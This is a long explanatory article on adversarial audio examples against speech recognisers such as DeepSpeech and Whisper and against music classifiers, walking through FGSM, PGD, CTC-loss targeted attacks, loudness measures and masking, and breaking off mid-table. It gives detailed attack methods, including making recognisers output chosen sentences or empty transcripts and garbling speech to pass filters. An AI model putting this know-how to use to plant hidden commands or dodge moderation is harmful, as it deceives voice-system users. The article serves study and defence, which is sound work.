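# Adversarial examples against speech recognition and music classifiers

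## What is an adversarial example in audio?

An adversarial example in audio is a recording that someone has altered slightly, by computation, so that a machine gives the wrong output while people hear much the same sound. The machine may be a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, or a classifier that identifies the genre of a song or the instrument in it. The alteration is a second, quieter signal, called the perturbation, added to the original. If x is the original recording and δ is the perturbation, the adversarial example is x + δ. An attacker searches for δ, usually with the help of the machine's internal numbers. Random noise at the same volume usually has little effect on the output.

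The idea comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" after finding that hardly visible changes could make a network label a variety of pictures "ostrich". In a test on handwritten digits, the network still got about half its answers right when random noise made the digits barely readable, but it got none right when the noise was computed to cause errors, even though that noise was only about a sixteenth as large. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a one-step method for making such inputs that audio researchers still use.

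### Sound as numbers

A computer stores sound as a waveform, a list of numbers called samples, each a measurement of air pressure. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) alters speech recordings that have 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Five seconds of speech is therefore 80,000 numbers, and an attacker can slightly change every one.

Most recognisers do not work on that list directly. They first turn it into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping stretches, called windows, and applies the discrete Fourier transform to each. For a window of N samples, x[0] to x[N−1], the transform is

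$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N}\right) - i\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\sin\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N}\right)$$

The size of X[k] measures the strength of the wave that completes k cycles within the window. Each window gives one column of the spectrogram. Longer windows separate neighbouring pitches better but locate sounds less precisely in time. *nnAudio* (Cheuk, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 2,048-sample window at 44,100 samples a second, which resolves frequencies about 21.5 Hz apart. This is too coarse to separate the two lowest notes of a piano, which differ by less than 2 Hz.

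Human hearing distinguishes low pitches more finely than high ones, and the mel scale imitates this. Software merges the many frequencies of the spectrogram into a few dozen mel bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, and usually takes the logarithm of the energy in each. The result is a log-mel spectrogram. Whisper, a publicly downloadable speech recogniser from OpenAI, is typical. It computes 80 mel bands from 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, which gives 100 columns for each second of sound (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022).

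Older speech systems also apply a discrete cosine transform to each log-mel column. This reduces the column to a handful of numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), that describe the broad shape of the spectrum. According to the review *Deep Learning for Audio Signal Processing* (2019), MFCCs were the usual choice in traditional audio processing, and log-mel spectrograms dominate in deep learning.

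An attacker can exploit this chain because every step has a derivative. The Fourier transform and the conversion to mel bands only multiply by fixed numbers and add. The logarithm has a derivative wherever there is any energy, and the layers of a neural network must have derivatives for training to work. The chain rule therefore gives the effect of a small change in any single sample on the final scores. Training uses the same calculation, called backpropagation, to adjust the model's parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the derivative with respect to each sample of the recording. The list of these derivatives is the gradient.

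The last operation, picking the best-scoring label or sentence, has no useful gradient because its output jumps from one answer to another. Attackers instead use the loss, the number that training minimizes, because it changes smoothly. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to a specified answer.

Backpropagating through the spectrogram and MFCC layers was not always routine. *Did you hear that?* (2018) described it as a hurdle for any gradient-based attack, but Carlini and Wagner did it the same year. Without it, an attacker has to alter the spectrogram and then look for a matching sound, which may not exist because the spectrogram's windows overlap and constrain one another. Prinz and Flexer (2020) gave this problem as their reason for working directly on the waveform in *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*.

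### The systems under attack

A single-label classifier has to choose one answer from a fixed list. The network that Prinz and Flexer attacked, for instance, chooses among 12 instruments and singing voices. It computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of one class lowers the combined probability of the others. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the specified class. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and it is about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

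Softmax does not suit music tagging, since a song can be rock, feature a guitar and sound melancholy all at once. *Evaluation of CNN-based Automatic Music Tagging Models* (Won, Ferraro and colleagues, 2020) describes tagging as a separate yes-or-no decision for each tag. A tagger typically passes each raw score through its own sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which gives a number between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the other tags' scores. MTG-Jamendo, a public collection of over 55,000 tracks, has 87 genre tags, 40 instrument tags and 56 mood or theme tags, according to *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026). With 183 separate answers, "the wrong output" is vague. One false tag may hardly matter, but an attacker may want to flip a single tag and leave the other 182 unchanged.

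Speech recognisers face a different problem, because they can't list and score every possible sentence. DeepSpeech, the system in Carlini and Wagner's experiments, uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC). It divides the audio into 50 frames a second, gives each frame a probability for every letter, and scores a text by adding up the probabilities of all the ways its letters could be spread across the frames.

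Whisper is an encoder-decoder recogniser. The encoder turns the log-mel spectrogram of up to 30 seconds of audio into an internal representation, h. The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) writes the probability of the next token as

$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

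Here y with the subscript "<i" means all the tokens before token i, and c is a short prompt that sets the language and the task. Each token in Whisper depends on the tokens before it, so an early mistake can cause errors in later ones, whereas the letter probabilities for one frame in a CTC recogniser do not depend on the letters chosen for other frames. The multilingual versions of Whisper also identify the language before transcribing, so an attacker can target that step too.

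A newer family of speech recognizers feeds the output of a speech encoder into a pretrained large language model. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) describes this as one of the three dominant designs today, along with CTC and encoder-decoder systems.

### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong output. A targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives the output the attacker chose. The standard for speech is often strict. Carlini and Wagner, for example, counted a success only when the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly. Untargeted attacks on speech can also be useful to an attacker. Olivier and Raj (2022) point out in *There is more than one kind of robustness* that someone who wants to get hateful speech past an automatic filter needs only a garbled transcript, which is much easier to produce than a chosen one. Carlini and Wagner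 dismissed untargeted attacks too quickly, on the basis that turning "sentence" into "sentense" helps nobody.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and all its parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters. One black-box method is to send the system many altered recordings and learn from its outputs. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) does this by combining gradient estimates with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the most promising candidates, mixes them and mutates them. Another method is to make the example on a stand-in model and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the real one. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transfer between image networks, even when the networks had no training pictures in common.

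White-box attacks require the model's parameters, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial service, so a white-box result does not by itself show that anyone could attack such a service. Access to the parameters is a realistic assumption for some systems, though, because Whisper's are public and many products build on models like it.

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each recording. A universal perturbation is one fixed signal that works on many recordings it was not made for. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) first showed that these exist for images. The difference matters for live speech, because nobody can tailor a perturbation to a sentence the speaker has not yet said. Some universal attacks on speech, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, play a short sound just before the speaker begins instead of adding a signal to the speech, so x + δ does not describe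 them.

### Two gradient methods

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. With f for the model, L for the loss and y for the correct answer, the perturbation is

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each sample, whether moving it up or down would raise the loss on the correct answer y. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the size of the slope. Multiplying by ε, a number the attacker picks, moves every sample by the same small amount. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen answer t and puts a minus sign in front, so that the step lowers the loss on t.

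Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect of such small changes to simple addition. Suppose the model's score were just a weighted sum of n samples, with every weight of magnitude m. Moving each sample by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, shifting it by roughly εm√n. For five seconds of speech, with n at 80,000, the computed change moves the score about 280 times as far as the random one. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply, and took the success of their one-step method as evidence.

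Because a real network does curve, the best direction changes as soon as the recording does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each. Prinz and Flexer write it for waveforms as

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_k} L(f(x+\delta_k), y)\big)\Big)$$

The search starts from a small random perturbation. At step k, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss at the current recording, x + δₖ, and moves every sample by the step size η in the direction that raises the loss. It then clips δ by resetting any value above +ε or below −ε to that limit. If the limit applies to total energy instead of to each sample, the algorithm shrinks the whole perturbation until it fits. Olivier and Raj ran 200 steps for each recording, which took about two minutes on one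 graphics processor for a mid-sized version of Whisper.

PGD has become the standard test largely because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no other method that uses only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from digits and small photographs, though, and Olivier and Raj say that targeted attacks on speech recognisers need additional optimisation tricks.

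### Measuring the perturbation and the damage

Papers usually state how loud a perturbation is as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert \delta\rVert_2}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared samples, so the ratio compares the two signals over their whole length. A higher value means a quieter perturbation. Every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude and a factor of a hundred in energy.

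| SNR | Average amplitude of the perturbation, relative to the recording |
|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1% |
| 30 dB | 3.2% |
| 20 dB | 10% |
| 10 dB | 32% |
| 0 dB | 100% |
| −10 dB | 316% |

When the signal-to-noise ratio is below zero decibels, the added disturbance is louder than the music it is meant to be hidden in, so the word "noise" is misleading. The ratio also doesn't determine what people hear, because a loud sound can cover a quieter one near it in frequency, and the formula doesn't account for that.

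Carlini and Wagner used another measure, which readers often confuse with SNR. They compared the perturbation's peak, meaning its largest sample, with the recording's peak, and the result is negative when the perturbation is quieter. Their average of −31 dB means that the perturbation's peak was about 2.8% of the recording's. This is not equivalent to an SNR of 31 dB. For example, a recording might peak at 1 but have an average amplitude of 0.1, if it is speech with pauses and a few loud syllables. A perturbation of +0.028 or −0.028 at every sample then measures −31 dB by peaks, but its SNR is only 11 dB because its average amplitude is 28% of the recording's. The sign convention also varies between papers. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reverses Carlini and Wagner's sign, so a higher value on its peak-based scale means less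 noise.

The damage to a transcript has its own measure, the word error rate (WER):

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S counts the words the system replaced, D the words it missed, I the words it inserted, and N the words spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off" and the transcript reads "turn the light of", two of four words are wrong and the WER is 50%. If the transcript is ten unrelated words, there are four substitutions and six insertions, and the WER is 250%. Values above 100% occur in practice, as when Olivier and Raj raised the WER of the smallest multilingual Whisper from 5.8% on clean speech to 103% with perturbations at 35 dB SNR. Some papers, including *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), cap WER at 100%, so the true value behind a reported 100% may be higher.

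That work also computes the WER against two different texts. A high WER against what the speaker said means that the attack did damage, while a low WER against the sentence the attacker wanted means that the attack came close. The measure is crude in both uses. Dropping the word "not" raises it as much as dropping "the", and Radford and colleagues found that just standardising spelling and punctuation before counting could cut it by up to half on some test sets. An error rate under attack therefore means little without the same model's rate on the clean recordings, scored in the same way.

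## How can a speech recogniser be made to write a chosen sentence?

An image classifier computes a score for every answer it can give, so an attacker knows which score to raise. A speech recogniser has far too many possible answers to score each one, since the 26 letters and the space make about 4 × 10²⁸ different strings of 20 characters. DeepSpeech, the system that Carlini and Wagner attacked, outputs only letter probabilities for each frame of audio, and a separate program, the decoder, searches for the text that fits them best. An attacker who wants a particular sentence has to change the sound so that the decoder returns exactly that sentence.

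An early attempt fell well short of this. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, attacked a recogniser similar to Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu. They wanted to raise the word error rate (WER), but it has no useful gradient, because it stays constant until a whole word changes. Attackers can raise the training loss instead, though nothing guarantees that a higher training loss means more wrong words. Cisse and colleagues replaced it with a loss that contains the error rate itself:

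$$L_H = P_{\gamma\sim N(0,1)}\big[g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\big]\cdot \mathrm{WER}(\hat y,y)$$

Here g is the recogniser's score for a text, y is the correct text and ŷ is a rival text. When the attack was only meant to cause errors, the rival was always "Forty Two". The first factor is the probability that the correct text's lead in score over the rival is smaller than γ, a random number from the standard normal distribution. As the lead shrinks, this probability rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1, which gives the attack a gradient to follow.

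The Houdini loss worked for garbling transcripts. On 2,620 clips of people reading audiobooks, the smallest perturbations Cisse and colleagues tried caused 2.3 times the word error rate that the CTC loss caused at the same size. About 100 listeners told the altered clips from the originals correctly only 53.73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the team played the clips to an Android phone, they also caused errors in Google Voice, which transcribed "her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted".

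They had much less success in choosing the words. They tried to change "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" to the similar-sounding "a green thank saint frenzier", but got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded quite different from the original, the transcript was often wrong but did not resemble the target at all. They concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on the vision systems they had also attacked.

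Six months later, Carlini and Wagner made a recogniser write every target sentence they tried, regardless of how the sentence sounded. They used the plain CTC loss, which Cisse and colleagues had set out to improve on. In a talk about the work, Carlini and Wagner called that loss the "only necessary change" to their existing image attack.

### How CTC scores a text

Each training recording comes with its transcript, but nobody has marked which stretch of sound belongs to which letter. People speak at different speeds, so no fixed rule can match them. CTC therefore adds up the probabilities of all the possible ways to match the sound to the transcript.

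For each frame of audio, the recogniser outputs either a letter or a blank, a symbol that stands for no letter. The sequence of outputs is called an alignment. To turn an alignment into text, the decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. If a dash stands for the blank, "aa–b" becomes "ab". A double letter needs a blank between the two letters, because otherwise "hello" would become "helo".

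Take a recogniser with only two letters, a and b, and a recording three frames long. Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Five alignments produce the text "ab". The probability of each is the product of its three entries:

| Alignment | Calculation | Probability |
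|---|---|---|
| a a b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| a b b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| a b – | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.036 |
| a – b | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.168 |
| – a b | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.063 |
| Total | | 0.519 |

The CTC loss for "ab" is −log 0.519, or 0.66. In general, for a target text t and letter probabilities y,

$$\text{CTC-Loss} = -\log \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(t,y)} \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

where Π(t, y) is the set of alignments that produce t and the product runs over the frames i.

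Suppose an attacker wants this recording to come out as "ba". The probabilities of the five alignments of "ba" add up to only 0.025, so the loss is 3.69, and the attack has to lower it. The gradient shows where a change would help most. Adding 0.01 to the probability of b in frame 1 would raise the total for "ba" by 0.0016, while adding 0.01 to the blank in that frame would raise it by only 0.0003. The attacker can change these probabilities only by finding a suitable change to the sound.

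Real speech has too many alignments to list. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives the number of alignments for T frames and U letters, none of them doubled, as the number of ways to choose T − U things from T + U. That is 5 in the example above, but about 10⁴⁰ for 100 frames and 50 letters, which is two seconds of fast speech in DeepSpeech. The total probability can instead be computed by merging alignments that have reached the same point in the text. In the example, after two frames, the alignments that have just output *a* have a combined probability of 0.27, those with a blank after the *a* have 0.24, and the one that has already reached *b* has 0.18. Any of these can continue with *b* in frame 3, which gives (0.27 + 0.24 + 0.18) × 0.7 = 0.483. The last one can also continue with a blank, which adds 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036. The total is again 0.519. This calculation consists of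 sums and products, so it is differentiable and an attacker can backpropagate through it.

The decoder does the reverse and looks for the most probable text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame and collapses the result. It is fast but can miss the most probable text. If two frames each give a probability of 0.4 to "a" and 0.6 to the blank, greedy decoding picks two blanks and outputs an empty text, which has a probability of 0.36. The text "a" has a probability of 0.64, because three alignments produce it. Beam search, the usual alternative, keeps a limited set of the most promising partial texts and adds up the probabilities of the alignments that lead to each. The choice of decoder affects how quiet the perturbation can be.

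### Searching for the perturbation

Carlini and Wagner begin with the obvious statement of the problem: find the quietest δ for which the transcript of x + δ is exactly t. The condition on the transcript has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a penalty and solve

$$\text{minimize } \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \text{CTC-Loss}(x+\delta,\,t) \quad\text{such that } \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

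The first term is the sum of the squared samples of the perturbation, so it favours a small δ. Minimising the CTC loss moves the transcript towards the target, and the constant c sets the weight of this loss. The condition on the right limits the perturbation's peak, measured in decibels relative to the recording's peak.

Carlini and Wagner measure success by the peak loudness, but they found that a search that minimizes the peak directly tends to oscillate without settling. The peak depends on a single sample, and lowering that sample just makes another the largest. The sum of squares depends on every sample, so they minimize that instead, while keeping the peak under a generous cap τ. Each time the attack succeeds, they lower the cap and continue from the current solution. They stop when the search can no longer find a solution under the cap.

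The choice of c matters too. In their earlier paper on images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the two found that on handwritten digits the attack rarely worked when c was below 0.1. Above 1 it always worked, but it made larger changes than necessary because reaching the target outweighed keeping δ small. They recommended using the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

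At each step, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the waveform:

$$\nabla_x L = J_{\text{MFCC}}^{\top}\, J_{\text{net}}^{\top}\, \nabla_y L$$

The rightmost factor, ∇ᵧL, shows how the loss depends on the letter probabilities. J_net holds the derivatives of those probabilities with respect to the network's inputs, the MFCCs, and J_MFCC holds the derivatives of the MFCCs with respect to the samples. Because the MFCC step takes a logarithm, the attacker has the most influence in the quiet parts of the spectrum. The derivative of log E is 1/E, so where the recording is ten times weaker in amplitude, a small perturbation of fixed amplitude changes the log energy about ten times as much.

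*Did you hear that?*, which appeared the same month, avoided this calculation by using a genetic algorithm. Its attack made the recogniser mistake one spoken command, such as "yes", for another in 87% of 4,500 attempts. But the recogniser chose from a short list of single words, so the result did not show whether the method could produce whole sentences. Each trial of a genetic algorithm gives one score, whereas a gradient gives a direction in which to change each of the tens of thousands of audio samples.

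Carlini and Wagner also optimise the whole recording at once. Earlier work on "hidden voice commands", which sound like noise to people, had built up the sound one frame at a time. DeepSpeech carries information from one frame to the next, so a change that helps it output one letter correctly can cause errors in the letters nearby. Optimising the whole recording can take these effects into account.

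The search takes up to 5,000 steps with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each audio sample. One example took about an hour on a single graphics card from 2017. Carlini and Wagner cut this to a few minutes each by working on ten at once, though every example then needed some individual fine-tuning. Audio files store whole numbers, so rounding could undo a finely balanced solution. Carlini and Wagner said in their talk that they added random noise during the search to prevent this.

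Nobody has isolated why this attack succeeded where *Houdini* had not. The two attacks used different recognisers and different limits on the perturbation. The loss function is unlikely to be the reason, since the attack with the simpler loss did better. The length of the search is a more plausible explanation.

### Making it quieter

An attacker who minimises the CTC loss wastes some of the perturbation on letters the recogniser already gets right. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but making the A more clearly an A also lowers the loss.

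Carlini and Wagner therefore add a refinement stage. They take a successful example from the first search and note the likeliest symbol in each frame. This gives one alignment, π, which they hold fixed. They then replace the CTC loss with a margin loss for each frame:

$$\ell(y,t)=\max\Big(\max_{t'\neq t} y_{t'}-y_t,\;0\Big)$$

This is the score of the best rival minus the score of the wanted symbol, or zero if the wanted symbol already leads. The new objective is

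$$\text{minimize } \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\sum_i c_i\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta)^i,\pi_i\big)\quad\text{such that } \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)<\tau$$

where f(x + δ)ⁱ holds the scores for frame i. Each frame has its own constant cᵢ, because some letters are harder to produce than others. A single constant would have to be large enough for the hardest letter, and the search would then push too hard on the easy ones.

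The paper prints the margin loss with the sign reversed, as the wanted symbol's score minus the best rival's. The toy recording shows why this can't be right. Suppose the target is "ba", with the alignment "b", blank, "a". In frame 1, "b" trails "a" by 0.5. In frame 2, the blank leads by 0.1, and in frame 3, "a" trails "b" by 0.6. The working formula gives losses of 0.5, 0 and 0.6, so the search changes the two wrong frames. The printed formula gives 0, 0.1 and 0, so minimizing it would leave the two wrong frames alone and worsen the only correct one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* has the correct sign, and the audio paper's text also describes the correct version, so the error is presumably only in the typesetting. The version that Carlini and Wagner published with the IEEE, an engineering society, repeats it.

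At the start of the refinement stage, every frame is already correct because π consists of the highest-scoring symbols. The margin loss is therefore zero, and only the size of δ is left to minimize. The perturbation shrinks until some letter is about to lose its lead, and only then does the loss counteract further shrinking. By the end of the search, many letters lead by very small margins.

Carlini and Wagner can guarantee the refined examples only for greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcript is often closer to the target than to the original sentence, but doesn't match the target exactly. Beam search adds up the probabilities of all the alignments of a text, while the refinement stage optimises the audio for only one. This is a serious limitation, because beam search is the normal choice. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, the paper behind the DeepSpeech design,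 used it with a language model, a program that scores how plausible a string of words is. The language model turned "arther n tickets for the game" into "are there any tickets for the game".

### Results

For their main experiment, Carlini and Wagner used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded sentences. They gave each clip ten incorrect target sentences, chosen at random from those short enough to fit the clip. All 1,000 attacks produced the exact target.

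| Attack | Perturbation's peak relative to the recording's | The same as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to another sentence | −31 dB on average | 2.8% |
| The same after refinement, greedy decoding only | −38 dB on average | 1.3% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB on average | 13% |
| Classical music to a sentence | −20 dB on average | 10% |
| Speech to an empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

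The perturbation's peak averaged −31 dB relative to the recording's, or about 2.8% of its amplitude. The 95% interval runs from −15 to −45 dB, which is about 18% at one end and 0.6% at the other. The abstract describes the altered audio as "over 99.9% similar" to the original, probably by squaring the 2.8%, which gives about 0.08%. That figure doesn't measure what people hear, which listening tests examined later.

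The refinement reduced the perturbation by 7 dB, to less than half its size. On images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* had found that the worst loss function gave perturbations about three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The CTC loss is the nearest equivalent for speech, so the pattern is the same, though weaker. For a recogniser with an ordinary decoder, however, the relevant figure is −31 dB.

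DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters a second, since each frame yields at most one. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute produces about 15. At the maximum rate, only one alignment is possible because every frame must contain a letter, leaving no room for blanks, so Carlini and Wagner could apply the margin loss directly. A text with double letters needs a few extra frames. In one demonstration, they altered a recording of "most of them were staring quietly at the big table" so that DeepSpeech transcribes it as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, as far as "the epoch of incredulity".

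Music took more steps, 20,000 for each five-second clip. In an example on Carlini and Wagner's web page, the recogniser transcribes four seconds of a perturbed Bach cello suite as "speech can be embedded in music". The music contains no speech to alter, so the perturbation has to supply all the evidence for every letter. Somewhat surprisingly, this takes only 11 dB more distortion than changing one sentence into another.

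Silencing speech was easiest. The target here is any sequence made up only of blanks and spaces, and the working form of the loss is

$$\ell(x)=\sum_i \max\Big(\max_{t'\notin\{\epsilon,\,\text{space}\}} f(x)^i_{t'}-\max_{t\in\{\epsilon,\,\text{space}\}} f(x)^i_t,\;0\Big)$$

where ε is the blank. (The printed formula has the same reversed sign.) No frame has to become a particular letter, and it is enough that in each one a blank or a space beats all the letters.

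This helps to explain why longer recordings are easier to attack. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a recording of "without the dataset the article is useless". An attacker who wanted "the art is" could mostly just silence sounds, because the needed ones are already there in the right order. With a shorter recording, the attacker has fewer sounds to choose from and has to create some that the speaker never made. Longer target sentences are harder to produce, and each extra character adds about 0.1 dB of distortion. Carlini and Wagner thought the two effects roughly cancelled, but they couldn't establish this statistically.

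The main result is unlikely to be luck, because the attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. The figures for music, silence and the maximum rate are less certain, because Carlini and Wagner don't report how many clips they used for them. All of these results come from white-box attacks that fed audio files directly into the model. The examples failed when played through a loudspeaker, although a louder perturbation could survive added noise or MP3 compression.

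### Why one step is not enough

The one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) can garble a transcript but can't produce a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner show why by tracking the CTC loss along two straight lines from the same recording, one in the FGSM direction and the other towards an adversarial example that the full search had already found.

The loss falls faster along the FGSM line at first, as expected, since the gradient describes the slope at the starting point, but it soon levels off. Along the other line, the loss falls more slowly but keeps falling until it drops below 10 and the transcript matches the target. A loss of 10 is still very high by everyday standards, because it gives the target a probability of about one in 22,000. The recogniser can still output the target because the remaining probability is spread over an enormous number of other strings.

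Carlini and Wagner attribute FGSM's failure to produce a chosen sentence in one step to the MFCC calculation and the network's many recurrent steps, which make the output curve sharply as the sound changes. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples work because networks behave almost like weighted sums, and Carlini and Wagner present the curvature as preliminary evidence against applying this explanation to audio. The evidence is weak, because the plot shows a single recording and FGSM's success in untargeted attacks suggests that the slope is a good guide over short distances. Even for images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes FGSM as a fast method that doesn't find the smallest changes. It is safer to conclude that a chosen sentence lies too far from the original to reach in one straight step, so the attacker has to keep recomputing the direction.

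### Do the changes follow the sounds of speech?

*Houdini* did best with targets that sounded like the original, so the later attack may also depend on phonetics. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of attack on DeepSpeech, trying to turn one clip from each of 109 English speakers into each of 16 phrases, from "yes" to long sentences packed with rare letters. They report that the perturbations go along with vowel centralization, in which vowels drift towards the neutral "uh" of "about", and with consonant substitutions.

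Dar and colleagues instead measured whether two speaker-verification systems, which check a person's identity by voice, still matched the altered clip to its speaker. They set the systems to accept a wrong speaker once in 1,000 comparisons. Both systems recognised every speaker when the target was "yes" or "open the door". When the target was a 108-character sentence, one system recognised 44% of speakers and the other 72%. This is good evidence that a targeted attack on the words can also disguise the voice. But the paper has no table showing which phonemes turned into which, so the evidence for the claim about vowels and consonants is much weaker.

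It is also unclear whether phonetics explains the differences between phrases. Dar and colleagues single out fricatives, hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh", as especially unstable. Yet when the target was "shhh she sees the sea fish", which is full of fricatives, the two systems still recognised 99% and 100% of speakers. They did worse with "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", at 91% and 98%. Length fits the results better. Longer targets need louder perturbations, as Carlini and Wagner had found, and a louder perturbation will disturb any system that analyses the voice. Separating the effects of phonetics and length would require comparing targets of equal length, with perturbations of equal loudness.

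The number of speakers in the results also falls as the targets get longer, from 109 for "yes" to 81 for the wizard target and 47 for a sentence of 123 characters. Dar and colleagues don't say why. Some clips may have been too short, since 123 characters need at least two and a half seconds at 50 frames a second, or the search may have failed. The perfect success rate of 2018 applied to targets that could fit in the clip, so it doesn't show that the attack works for any sentence on any clip.

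### An old recogniser

DeepSpeech, designed by Hannun and colleagues in 2014, has five hidden layers, only one of which passes information between frames. It got 16.0% of words wrong on a standard test of telephone conversations, then the best published result. Mozilla released its own open-source version in November 2017, about six weeks before the attack appeared. Mozilla's *A Journey to &lt;10% Word Error Rate* (2017) reported an error rate of 6.5% on clean audiobook recordings and called this close to human performance. Mozilla archived the code in June 2025, three months before the phonetics study came out, and its *Project DeepSpeech* page now describes the project as discontinued.

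The examples depend on the model's parameters as well as its design. Carlini and Wagner's web page gives a checksum that identifies the exact model file listeners need to reproduce the transcripts. Another version of DeepSpeech has different parameters and may well transcribe the same audio differently.

The first search should also work on newer recognisers, because it needs only a differentiable loss for the target text, which training already requires. The refinement stage depends more on CTC, because it needs a fixed alignment of letters to frames. Whisper has no such alignment, so an attacker has to adapt the method.

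## Can people hear the difference?

Carlini and Wagner's perturbations peaked at only 2.8% of the recording's amplitude on average. Yet when Qin, Carlini and colleagues played people clips made with that attack for *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), the listeners heard noise in 66% of them.

Amplitude is a poor guide to what people hear. Carlini and Wagner's limit is the same for every sample, so it allows as much perturbation in a pause as in a loud vowel, and in the pause nothing covers it. The ear is also much more sensitive at some frequencies than at others. A standard approximation of the quietest audible tone, in decibels, is

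$$\mathrm{ATH}(f) = 3.64 f^{-0.8} - 6.5\,e^{-0.6(f-3.3)^2} + 10^{-3} f^4$$

where f is the frequency in kilohertz. This "threshold in quiet" is about 23 dB at 100 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz. (Zero on this scale is a reference level close to the limit of hearing, not silence.) A tone at 100 Hz therefore needs roughly 25 times the amplitude of one at 3,300 Hz before anyone can hear it.

### How masking works

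A loud sound, called the masker, makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. This effect is called masking, and the masking threshold is the level a second sound has to exceed before people can hear it. MP3 compression saves space by discarding detail below this threshold. An attacker can instead add sound below it.

Researchers measure the distance between two frequencies in Barks, a unit based on how finely the ear separates pitches. The range from 20 Hz to 16 kHz covers 24 Barks, and around 1 kHz one Bark is about 160 Hz wide. Qin and colleagues use a textbook formula for the threshold. A masker with level P, at position b on the Bark scale, hides a sound Δ Barks away up to the level

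$$T = P - 6.025 - 0.275\,b + \begin{cases} 27\Delta & \text{if } \Delta \le 0\\ \big(-27 + 0.37\max(P-40,\,0)\big)\Delta & \text{if } \Delta > 0\end{cases}$$

For a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, which lies at 8.5 Barks, the formula gives these values:

| Frequency of the second sound | Distance from the tone | Loudest level the tone can hide |
|---|---|---|
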